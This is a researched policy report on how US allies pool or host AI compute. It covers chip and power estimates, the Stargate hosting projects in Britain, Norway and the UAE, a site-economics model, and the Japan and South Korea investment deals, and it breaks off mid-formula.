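# Pooled compute and joint frontier AI infrastructure among allied states

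## What pooling AI compute means and why allies consider it

Pooled compute is computing capacity that two or more states fund, host, govern or use together. "Compute" means the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, measured in chips or in megawatts of data-center power. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and American companies own most of the global total. Governments allied with the United States have tried several ways to get a share. Some host American data centers, and some invest in data centers in the United States. European states buy supercomputers together through a common body, EuroHPC. There are also plans, not yet carried out, for a joint laboratory that would train its own models.

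### Chips, clusters and weights

An AI chip is a processor designed to do a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Most of the figures below are based on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a leading example. One chip costs about as much as a new car, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. Nearly all leading chips are made by one company, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, so even the United States depends on a partner for its supply. A cluster is a group of a few thousand to several hundred thousand chips, with fast connections between them so that they can share one job.

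To train a model, chips run text and other data through it and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. For a recent frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), this takes about 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take some 400 million years. AI companies finish in a reasonable time by using hundreds of thousands of chips at once. At the three developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, the final training run took less than a quarter of research and development compute. The rest went on experiments, failed attempts and models that were never released. A government that plans for only one training run would therefore have a fraction of the compute that a frontier developer uses.

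Inference is running the finished model for users. One answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, so a training run uses about as much computation as a trillion answers. ChatGPT had around a billion weekly users in June 2026, who would reach that total after asking a thousand questions each. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more computation per request than chatbots do.

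Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Different parties can control the chips and the weights, which matters for almost every arrangement between allies. For example, a country may host a foreign company's cluster but have no right to the weights stored on it.

### From chips to megawatts

Governments negotiate over data-center sites in megawatts and buyers order chips by the thousand, so comparing the two requires a figure for power per chip. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what a frontier laboratory without the United States would need, Leicht (2026) estimates that about 3 million Blackwell-class chips would require 5 to 6 gigawatts of total data-center power. That is 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 1.8. The chip itself draws about 1 kilowatt at full load, and the remainder powers cooling,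 networking and the rest of the building.

Leicht warns that these numbers could be off by a lot, but they can be checked against real sites. xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips, mostly of an older type, and needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 newer chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025, or at least 2 kilowatts per chip. Based on these two sites, 1.8 kilowatts per chip looks accurate to within about a fifth.

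At that rate, a small 10-megawatt site holds about 5,500 chips. Meta expects to open the first phase of a 1.7-gigawatt data center by early 2028, and 1.7 gigawatts would power about 940,000 Blackwell-class chips. The European Union's planned "AI gigafactories", with around 100,000 chips each, would each need about 180 megawatts, a little over a tenth of the Meta site's power.

Leicht estimates that the 3 million chips, installed in reasonably secure buildings, would cost $275–300 billion, or about $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. He deliberately set this above what the large cloud companies pay, because a new public buyer would lack their experience and enter a crowded market.

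Megawatts measure electricity, but the amount of calculation per watt varies. Leading chips do about 40 percent more calculation per watt each year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of regional shares, puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in computing power, because Chinese hardware is less efficient.

### Where the compute is and who pays for it

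The newest count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 27, 2026), reports that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including the Gulf states, India and all of America's allies, share the remaining 18 percent or so. The concentration seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent.

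Phillips-Robins and colleagues use an older figure, still widely cited, that places almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. It comes from an earlier Epoch AI database of known clusters, whereas the October count tracks chips through customs records, so the difference between 75 and 72 percent is not evidence of a decline. Customs records probably give the better picture, because lists of known sites miss a lot of compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes 60-odd giant data centers that together hold only about 27 percent of the compute in use.

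Europe 2031 estimates Europe's share at about 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. It forecasts that Europe will have around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026; the world had about 30 at the start of that year. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. They found no major operating concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

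These figures count compute by location. Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71 percent of world AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An American company's data center in Norway counts toward Norway's share by location and the company's share by ownership. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw the same distinction across the whole industry, between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the territory where the work takes place, and point out that neither connection by itself gives a government control. The 18 percent of compute located outside the United States and China therefore overstates how much governments there can direct.

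Public AI supercomputers have been falling behind private ones for years. The largest known public system in May 2025, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of the privately owned Colossus. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* database shows total public capacity growing 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold, so the ratio of private to public capacity grows by half every year.

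Allies consider pooling mainly because of money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put compute spending by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion in 2026, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) later put the total for five of them above $700 billion. National projects elsewhere are in the low billions. Canada, for example, has committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, meaning compute it could keep using without anyone else's permission. The companies spend that much in a little over a day. At Leicht's price, $2 billion would buy about 20,000 installed chips, or fewer if the sum is in Canadian dollars.

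Pooling narrows the spending gap with American companies but does not close it. The 500,000 chips in all five of the gigafactories the EU has promised would cost about $50 billion at the same price, or about 7 percent of what the American companies spend in a year. Leicht's joint laboratory would cost $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of the American companies' spending. But those companies also have to serve a mass market, which a laboratory would not have to do in its early years.

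### Five forms of pooling

Allied states use or discuss five types of arrangement. The types differ in who pays, who owns the hardware, who operates it and who may use it.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns | Who operates | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Mostly companies; the host country supplies land, power and permits | An American firm, or a developer that leases to one | Usually an American firm | The firm and its customers; the host only by agreement |
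| Financing | Allied governments, funds or companies, through loans or shares | A company in the United States, in which the investors may hold a stake | American firms | The firms that rent the site; investors get a return, and chips only if they bargain for them |
| Joint purchase | Member states and a common budget | The joint body, alone or with the host state | A computing center in the host state | Researchers and companies from member states, by application |
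| Linking national machines | Each state, for its own | Each state or its institutions | Each national center | Approved researchers from partner countries, for an agreed share |
| Joint laboratory (proposed) | Member states, possibly with private investors | The laboratory or its members | The laboratory's own staff | The laboratory; its charter would settle members' rights to the models |

A deal can fit more than one of these rows. For instance, France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a data-center venture worth more than $30 billion, which combines a host country with another state's capital and does not involve the US government.

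Hosting and financing are attractive because companies that already have money, customers and chip orders do the building, which makes it faster. Abilene received its first chips in June 2025, the same month the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its gigafactories. A year later, construction had not begun on any of the gigafactories. The drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that a host or investor starts with no claim on the computing time, while members of a joint purchase have one from the beginning. Only a joint laboratory would exist mainly to produce model weights of its own.

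### What each side wants

Limited electricity supply is the first reason the United States is interested in pooling compute with allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the expected demand of AI data centers, more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, with an American grid of about 1,250 gigawatts. By one estimate, that grid gained only around 50 gigawatts of steady capacity between 2000 and 2023. New data centers in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Local opposition is also growing, and legislators in several states have proposed bills to block construction. As early as July 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended building with Australia and the United Kingdom to get around such bottlenecks.

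It is less clear how badly the United States needs the help. Ostrovsky expects American power generation to "probably" keep up, because electricity is cheap compared with chips and companies that can afford the chips will find a way to power them. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive and that on-site gas works poorly for gigawatt sites.

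In their own financial model, however, the United States ranks near the top of ten countries as a place to build, largely because projects there take about 24 months. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $543 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. If American projects took a year longer, the country would fall to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. An ally's offer of land and power is therefore worth most to American firms if building at home slows down and the ally can build quickly. Germany has little to offer them because it is the slowest of the ten to build.

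The other American motives depend less on forecasts. The buildout will cost trillions of dollars over the coming decade, and allied countries have large savings; Norway's state pension fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Many foreign customers are legally required to keep some of their data in their own country, so a cloud company that wants their business has to build near them. Rivalry with China is another motive. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a policy memo, describes a narrow and probably shrinking window in which the United States can shape how AI spreads, with middle powers (substantial economies that have no frontier AI industry) as its partners, customers and suppliers. Relying on the Gulf instead carries the risk of attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

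The most pressing motive for allies is access. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, because of concerns about cybersecurity at home. Allied countries lost the model too. Leicht thinks nobody in Washington had seriously considered the effect on them. He finds this more worrying than a deliberate threat because it leaves allies little to negotiate about.

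Allies also have economic motives. A data center brings construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add a longer-term worry: if automation moves income from wages to corporate profits, a country that only imports AI services could lose part of its tax base and get nothing in return. Defense ministries have a separate reason, because a military that runs its models on foreign machines may find them slow or unavailable in a crisis. Another motive is influence over the rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a partnership would give its members more weight in AI governance than they have separately, and cites the particle-physics center CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

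Analysts disagree about how much of this a country can get by hosting the machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think hosting gives a country real leverage, because it can tax, inspect and regulate a company that has sunk billions into its territory. They suggest that even a single-digit percentage of world compute would carry weight if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline, much as oil exporters can withhold supply. But they concede that the host does not automatically control the models, and that a local copy soon falls behind without updates from the provider. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says more bluntly that governments that welcome foreign data centers are "largely ordering takeout", and that even in Canada American cloud providers operate key facilities under American law. A host could switch off the power, but the provider could withhold the model,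 so it is unclear whether sharing compute on these terms would strengthen the alliance or mainly make allies more dependent on American firms.

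## American data centers in partner countries: what was pledged and what was built

Governments have announced hosting deals measured in gigawatts and tens of billions of dollars, but few of the best-known projects are running. In 2025 OpenAI attached its Stargate brand to projects in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Britain. It paused the British project in April 2026, before construction began. That same month, Microsoft took capacity in Norway that OpenAI had been negotiating for. The Emirati project is under construction, but the Emirati government is redesigning the wider campus because of the war with Iran.

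### From announcement to operation

A hosting deal usually becomes public long before it is binding. The announcement may rest on a memorandum or a letter of intent, and its wording can be loose. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said only that the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, meaning it would consider renting them. The UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, published the same day, said more firmly that OpenAI would "take" up to 8,000 chips.

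Next the developer needs a site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that land accounts for about 1 percent of capital cost, or some $61 million for a 100-megawatt data center on generous assumptions. Specialist firms often prepare several sites in parallel and sell the viable ones, so a developer can drop a location without losing much.

The grid connection tends to take longest. The operator has to check that the network can carry the new load, and often has to add lines and transformers. Large transformers alone take more than two years to arrive in North America. Reported waits for new data centers run up to 10 years in the Netherlands, 5 to 7 years in the United Kingdom, more than 5 in the Kanto region around Tokyo and more than 2 in Queensland. Developers lengthen the queue by filing speculative and duplicate requests. Industry insiders say that two-thirds of the requests "vanish"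 once developers have to pay. Where local rules allow it, a company can run gas turbines on the site and connect to the grid later. Permits come at around the same stage, and the delay matters more than the fees, which are well under 1 percent of the total cost.

The first large commitment normally comes from the anchor tenant, the customer whose long lease lets the developer borrow the money to build. Even a lease may not hold if the developer cannot deliver on time. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 from an agreement to be the anchor tenant at Loughton, near London, after the grid connection was delayed into the 2030s. The statements Patrizio quotes from Microsoft and the developer do not mention compensation.

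Once the developer has a tenant, it can raise debt. After that, delays add interest, and a long delay can force the parties to renegotiate or abandon the project. The chips typically arrive at the end of construction. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of capital cost, so most of the announced sum remains unspent until the building is nearly ready. After the first chips begin running, a 100-megawatt site needs roughly another year to reach full capacity.

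Before signing a lease, a company can let a pledge lapse and lose only what it has spent on land, fees and planning. After signing, it may owe something to the developer or the lenders. The host government can claim a penalty only if it has signed a contract of its own. The Guardian found in March 2026 that the British government had issued a press release about a £1.9 billion investment contract with the developer Nscale that nobody had signed.

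### What Washington contributes

The US government formally promotes these deals through the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department set up under a July 2025 order from President Trump. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and cloud services to models, security and applications, and state who will build, own and operate the data centers. If the government selects a package, the companies behind it can seek federal export finance. The Export-Import Bank offers loans and guarantees, the Development Finance Corporation offers equity and political-risk insurance, and the Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies. The full-package design suits American suppliers better than it suits countries that want American chips but their own operators and models.

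The three Stargate announcements came in May, July and September 2025, before the order's late-October deadline for the Commerce Department to set up the program, so they cannot be credited to it. The Norwegian site got a $790 million loan in 2026, but the named lenders include no American export-finance agency. National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway* lists the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the Nordic banks DNB, Nordea and SEB, and Eksfin. Eksfin is Norway's export-credit agency, so Norway is the state taking a risk on this project.

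The U.S. government's visible contribution to these deals was diplomatic. The U.S. and UAE presidents attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents as part of a new technology framework between the two governments. The British announcement accompanied a technology agreement signed during Trump's state visit. The U.S. government also decides whether the chips may be exported, and on what conditions.

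### Britain

Stargate UK was a small project that British ministers presented as part of a £31 billion package of technology investments. Its main site was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the first 8,000 chips would have needed about 14 megawatts, and the eventual 31,000 about 56 megawatts.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on April 9, 2026, saying it would go ahead when "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) adds that the company was cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing. By then nobody had applied for planning permission or begun construction at Cobalt Park. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) says the Guardian reported in July that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before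 announcing the project.

Loughton was a separate project, announced during the same state visit. Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips there for Microsoft by early 2027, drawing 50 megawatts. A Guardian reporter who visited in March 2026 found a working scaffolding yard and no sign of construction. At the time Nscale said it had bought the land, official records still listed another company as the owner. By September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) had reported the power problem that led Microsoft to withdraw a month later. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

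In one British project that is going ahead, Nscale, Nvidia and the telecoms company BT are installing up to 14 megawatts of AI capacity at three existing BT sites. That roughly equals the first phase of Stargate UK, though it is a fraction of the full plan, as The Next Web points out. The project avoids several of the steps that stopped the other two because BT already has the buildings.

### Norway

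In July 2025 Nscale launched Stargate Norway at Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, with OpenAI and the Norwegian industrial group Aker, and set a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Two months after the launch, Microsoft signed a contract for part of the site. The contract was worth $6.2 billion and covered 52,000 chips, according to European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO*.

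OpenAI discussed renting capacity but never reached an agreement. On April 15, 2026, six days after the British pause, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at Narvik, bringing its total to about 82,000, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports. The $790 million loan followed, with an option to double it and add 115 megawatts. At Leicht's price per installed chip, $790 million would pay for about 8,000 chips, a tenth of Microsoft's total, so most of the money for the hardware must come from other sources.

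Narvik will probably miss its original date by a wide margin. Nscale had about 25,000 chips running across all its sites when it sought a US listing in the autumn of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. Even if all of them were at Narvik, the site would have a quarter of the chips promised for the end of the year.

The change of tenant made little practical difference to Norway. Another American company will use the machines, the construction work is the same, and the lease gives Norwegian users no evident claim on the computing time. But the episode shows that a site with power can go ahead after losing the customer named in the announcement.

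### The United Arab Emirates

The first and largest pledge came in May 2025, when the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data center, Stargate UAE. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the work with American partners. Five gigawatts is more than London uses on average. At full capacity, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

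State-backed companies kept building through the war and took measures to protect workers at its height, people familiar with the project told the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية for *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Iran had publicly threatened the Stargate site and had already hit Amazon's data centers in the region. By September 2026 the Emirati government was revising the 5-gigawatt plan, six people told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A network of smaller, fortified sites is to replace the single ten-square-mile campus, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026).

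The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described them as expected before the end of the year. If they open on time, those 200 megawatts will have taken about 19 months from the unveiling, which is fast. Epoch AI's middle estimate for completing the whole first phase, which it sizes at 1.4 gigawatts, is January 2028. That estimate came before news of the redesign, and several dispersed sites need more power lines, guards and construction than one campus does.

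### India and Australia

India has tried to attract American data centers by announcing a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think faster approvals would have been cheaper, and India's long project timelines support that view. The data-center company Colt needed six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt site there. A typical power line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to build, not counting delays from land disputes.

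Australia plans a gigawatt-scale project, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier. Australia's National AI Plan could give qualifying data centers a faster route through approvals, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not yet know whether that route will save developers any time.

### Counting what exists

The table compares the announcements with what has followed. Where developers gave only chip numbers, 1.8 kilowatts per chip converts them to megawatts.

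| Project | Pledged | Contracted or under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK | 8,000 chips by March 2026, later 31,000 (14 to 56 MW) | None; paused in April 2026 | None |
| Loughton, England | 23,040 chips by early 2027 (50 MW) | No construction by March 2026; Microsoft left in October | None |
| Northumberland, England | 720 MW | Site work under way | None; due in 2028 or 2030 |
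| Narvik, Norway | 100,000 chips by end of 2026 (180 MW) | About 82,000 chips for Microsoft; site designed for 230 MW | At most 25,000 chips, Nscale's total at all its sites |
| Sines, Portugal | About 79,000 chips (140 MW) | All for Microsoft | Any running chips fall within the same 25,000 |
| Abu Dhabi | 5 GW campus | 1 GW | First 200 MW still awaited in late October 2026 |

These pledges come to a little over 6 gigawatts. Nscale's 25,000 running chips would need about 45 megawatts, and Abu Dhabi's first phase would bring the operating total to around 245 megawatts, or 4 percent of the pledges. Most of the 6 gigawatts was never due by 2026, so it is fairer to judge projects against their own dates. Stargate UK missed its date, Loughton cannot meet its original one without another source of power, and Narvik is far behind schedule. Abu Dhabi may still be on time. It is too early to judge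 Sines, where Microsoft's main order is for 66,000 chips from Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin.

Investment totals are harder to check than chip counts because they can combine new money, existing plans and sums that nobody has offered. In September 2025, for example, the UK government announced £30 billion for an "AI Growth Zone" in north-east England, a different total from the £31 billion package of the same week. The investment firm Blackstone had "already committed" £10 billion of this, so that part was an existing plan, and Blackstone's European chairman described it as "projected". The other £20 billion, two-thirds of the total, was "potential" investment from unnamed future partners. Stargate UK was separate from the Blackstone money, and the government's release gave no figure for it.

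Dates shift in a similar way. In the same release, the government expected the Blackstone campus in Northumberland to open in 2028 and the whole zone to reach 1.1 gigawatts within six years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that planning documents for a 720-megawatt data center in Northumberland, evidently the same campus, give 2030 for the start of operations and 2036 for completion.

The British government did not verify these figures. Its science and technology department told the Guardian that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". An earlier official total of £14 billion also relied on figures that companies reported themselves.

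Capacity figures can also mislead. According to The Next Web, Nscale has 831 megawatts of data-center capacity "today" and about 25,000 chips running. Those chips would use around 5 percent of that power, so most of the capacity cannot yet be in use for AI. The company has nearly 289,000 chips active or on contract, and Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of its contracts by value. If either changes its plans, several host countries could lose a tenant at once.

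### Carnegie's model of site economics

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips in each of Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Chips cost about the same everywhere, but construction costs, electricity prices, taxes and building time vary by country.

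In the model, a chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 percent of the time. At that price, a full site earns nearly $200 million a month. The rental price falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. The model covers twelve years of operation and discounts each year's cash flow at 6 percent, the estimated real cost of capital for a big technology company. It then adds a terminal value of eight times average yearly operating earnings for what the site is worth afterwards. This gives an American site a value of roughly $10 billion.

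Each building time is the average of two scenarios, one in which the company starts on gas turbines and one in which it waits for the grid. In the United States these take 18 and 30 months, for an average of 24. The average is 22 months in the Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These times are counted from when a project has its main permits and a plan for power, so they exclude early site work. All of them are judgments based on a limited number of real projects, and the researchers have only moderate to low confidence in the figures outside the United States.

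Leaving out the war, the Emirates rank first, with a site worth 3.5 percent more than an American one. The United States is second, Finland third, Canada fourth, India fifth and Germany last. In a scenario with a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital cost a year, the Emirates fall to 1.7 percent below the United States. In a longer war, with a one-year delay and insurance at 1 percent, they drop to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind. Even the second scenario may understate the cost of insurance. By one estimate, insurers were charging 5 percent of the insured amount for Gulf war cover after the fighting began.

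The $543 million cost of a one-year delay is about 5.5 percent of the American site's value, and most of it follows directly from the discount rate. At 6 percent a year, a site that earns the same money a year later is worth 1/1.06 of what it was, a loss of 5.7 percent, or $566 million on $10 billion. For a company that can raise money at 6 percent, the estimate therefore depends little on the other assumptions. A developer that pays 10 percent would lose about 9 percent. The calculation leaves out the benefit to an AI company of training its next model sooner, which could be larger than either loss.

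It is less certain how much extra a company should pay for electricity to open a year early. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it should pay at least double the American price, because doubling the price costs the site $441 million, which is less than the delay would cost. The consultancy CRA (2025) put the premium at only about 25 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from the type of building, since an idle year wastes much more when the building is meant to hold expensive chips. CRA assumed a capital cost of $12 million per megawatt, plus $1 million a year to keep the technology current, while Leicht's figures for an AI site work out at more than $50 million per megawatt.

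The weakest assumption is that a site earns the same revenue in every country. The researchers checked cloud prices for an older chip and found most of their countries within a 10 percent band, but South Korea was 23 percent higher. In their model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5 percent. A lasting 10 percent difference in price would therefore change a site's value by about 17 percent, more than the gap between the Emirates in first place and the Emirates in sixth. South Korea, which ranks near the bottom on speed, could even rank first overall. The researchers accept that it may be more competitive than its ranking suggests.

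### Testing the model on Britain and Norway

Loughton fits the model well. Nscale promised power by early 2027, although the British average of 34 months implied the summer of 2028. The grid operator then offered a connection in the 2030s. At the model's discount rate, a three-year delay cuts a project's value by about 16 percent, and Microsoft left. It kept its contracts with Nscale in Norway and Portugal, so access to power is the obvious difference between the sites. Microsoft said its decision concerned "a single site".

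Stargate UK fits less well, because OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat electricity prices as secondary to speed. Their numbers support OpenAI's explanation more than their summary does. Industrial electricity in Britain costs about three times as much as in the United States. If doubling the American price costs a site $441 million, tripling it costs about $880 million, while the extra ten months that a British project takes cost only around $450 million. Speed matters most in comparisons between countries with similar electricity prices, which Britain and the United States do not have. A large data center may pay less than the average industrial price, but the discount would have to be steep to bring the added electricity cost below the cost of the delay.

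Expensive power cannot fully explain why OpenAI did not sign in Britain, because it did not sign in Norway either, where industrial electricity costs roughly a quarter as much. Its wish to limit spending before a stock-market listing would account for both decisions. A model of sites cannot predict a motive like this, which depends on one tenant's finances.

The model has no figures for Norway. Finland, the nearest comparison, ranks high because it issues permits quickly and in parallel, and its power system has spare wind capacity. Narvik's history is consistent with that ranking in one respect, since another customer was ready to take the space when OpenAI failed to sign. A Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie researchers that "power rules everything right now" and that any site with power will find demand. But few chips are running at Nscale, which suggests that even a well-placed Nordic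 site takes longer to fill than its developer first promises.

### Local opposition in the United States

Opposition to data centers in the United States has strengthened the case for building abroad. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, November 2026) proposed global partnerships as the solution, while urging companies and politicians to rebuild trust at home so that the country keeps its lead over China. Costs grow roughly in proportion to size, so by Carnegie's numbers a one-year delay to a 1-gigawatt American site would cost about $5.4 billion.

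Few allied countries could offer a company that one-year saving, though. Even if opposition stretched the American average to 36 months, only Finland, Canada and India would join the Emirates as clearly faster places to build. Britain would be only two months faster than the United States, and its electricity would still be expensive. South Korea and Germany would still be slower. The argument therefore applies to only a few countries, and the fastest of them, the Emirates, is exposed to war.

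A developer that meets resistance in Virginia can also try another state before it tries another country. Texas approved gas turbines for OpenAI's Abilene site in eleven days, and Amazon had nearly 500 megawatts running in Indiana within eighteen months. Companies that do leave the United States may not choose treaty allies. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, expects them to look to Latin America for "a more pliant environment".

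Voters in partner countries could easily raise the same objections about electricity bills and land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that lawsuits and public distrust can delay projects for years in any free society. They advise governments not to subsidize data centers, but to speed up approvals for projects that meet conditions such as paying for grid upgrades or using clean power. The same approach could strengthen the host's weak claim on the machines. Getting a 100-megawatt site running a year sooner is worth around half a billion dollars to the company, so a government that can do this could ask for some of the computing time in return. It has to ask before it grants the permits and the grid connection, because it has much less to offer afterwards.

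## Allied money for AI infrastructure in the United States

Japan and South Korea have promised the United States $900 billion of investment in exchange for lower tariffs, and much of what they have committed so far is for power plants that would supply data centers. The American president picks the projects, and the US government controls the companies that hold them and takes at least half of the cash those companies distribute. Neither country gets computing time in return for its investment. By August 2026, Japan's state lender and partner banks had signed about $6.5 billion in loans for three of the power plants.

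### Tariff cuts for investment

Both pledges came out of trade negotiations. In July 2025 Japan agreed to invest $550 billion, and the Trump administration cut a planned 25 percent tariff on Japanese goods to 15 percent. The tariff on Japanese cars also fell to 15 percent, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *The U.S.–Japan Investment Deal and What It Means for South Korea*. South Korea then got a 15 percent rate for a $350 billion pledge. That pledge includes $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other strategic investments, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), and only the $200 billion is relevant to AI. The shipbuilding money has no profit-sharing rule, Korea's trade minister said in Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment*.

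The terms are in two memoranda. The US–Japan text, in the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Memorandum of Understanding*, is dated September 4, 2025, and the United States and South Korea signed theirs on November 14. Neither is legally binding, and either side can end its memorandum by written notice. The United States relies on tariffs to enforce the terms. The US order that lowered tariffs on Japanese goods lets the president change them again if Japan does not meet its commitments, according to CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the day after the Japanese signing that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan broke the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025).

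### Who chooses and who pays

An American investment committee chaired by Lutnick recommends projects to the president, who chooses. The committee should consult the partner government before recommending a project. Japanese or Korean officials can then raise strategic and legal concerns, but they have no vote.

| Term | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $550 billion | $200 billion, apart from shipbuilding |
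| Who decides | US president | US president |
| Deadline | Investments by January 19, 2029 | Commitments by the same date; payments can follow later |
| Time to pay | At least 45 business days after notice | The same, in installments tied to project milestones |
| Yearly cap | None | $20 billion |
| Refusal | Allowed after consultation, with a smaller share of returns and possible tariffs | The same |
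| Who runs the investment companies | US government or its nominees | US government or its nominees |
| Suppliers | Japanese firms ahead of comparable foreign ones | The same for Korean firms, plus Korean project managers |

The annual cap lets South Korea spread its $200 billion over ten years or more, while Japan would have to average more than $160 billion a year to invest $550 billion by its deadline. Korea needed the cap because its foreign-exchange reserves are a little over $400 billion, and large dollar purchases could push down the won. Korea can also ask to change the timing or amount of payments if they unsettle the market, according to Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*.

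Korea also built more checks at home. Its memorandum limits the committee to "commercially reasonable" projects, meaning those the committee expects to earn enough to cover interest and any arrears. Herald Business reports that a stricter Korean rule from June 2026 lets a project proceed only if Korea's projected returns cover the full principal and interest. Korea's first projects came later than Japan's partly because setting up the institutions to apply such rules took time, according to Korea Economic Institute's *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU*.

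### Dividing the returns

Under the Japanese memorandum, a project's available cash goes "50% to USA and 50% to Japan (net of U.S. Taxes)" until each government has received a set sum, the Deemed Allocation Amount. After that, 90 percent goes to the United States and 10 percent to Japan.

It would be easy to read this as a single switch, with Japan recovering its whole investment before its share falls to 10 percent. The appendix defines the sum differently, as something close to a loan installment:

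*Installment = interest on the unpaid balance + investment ÷ 20 + any earlier shortfall*

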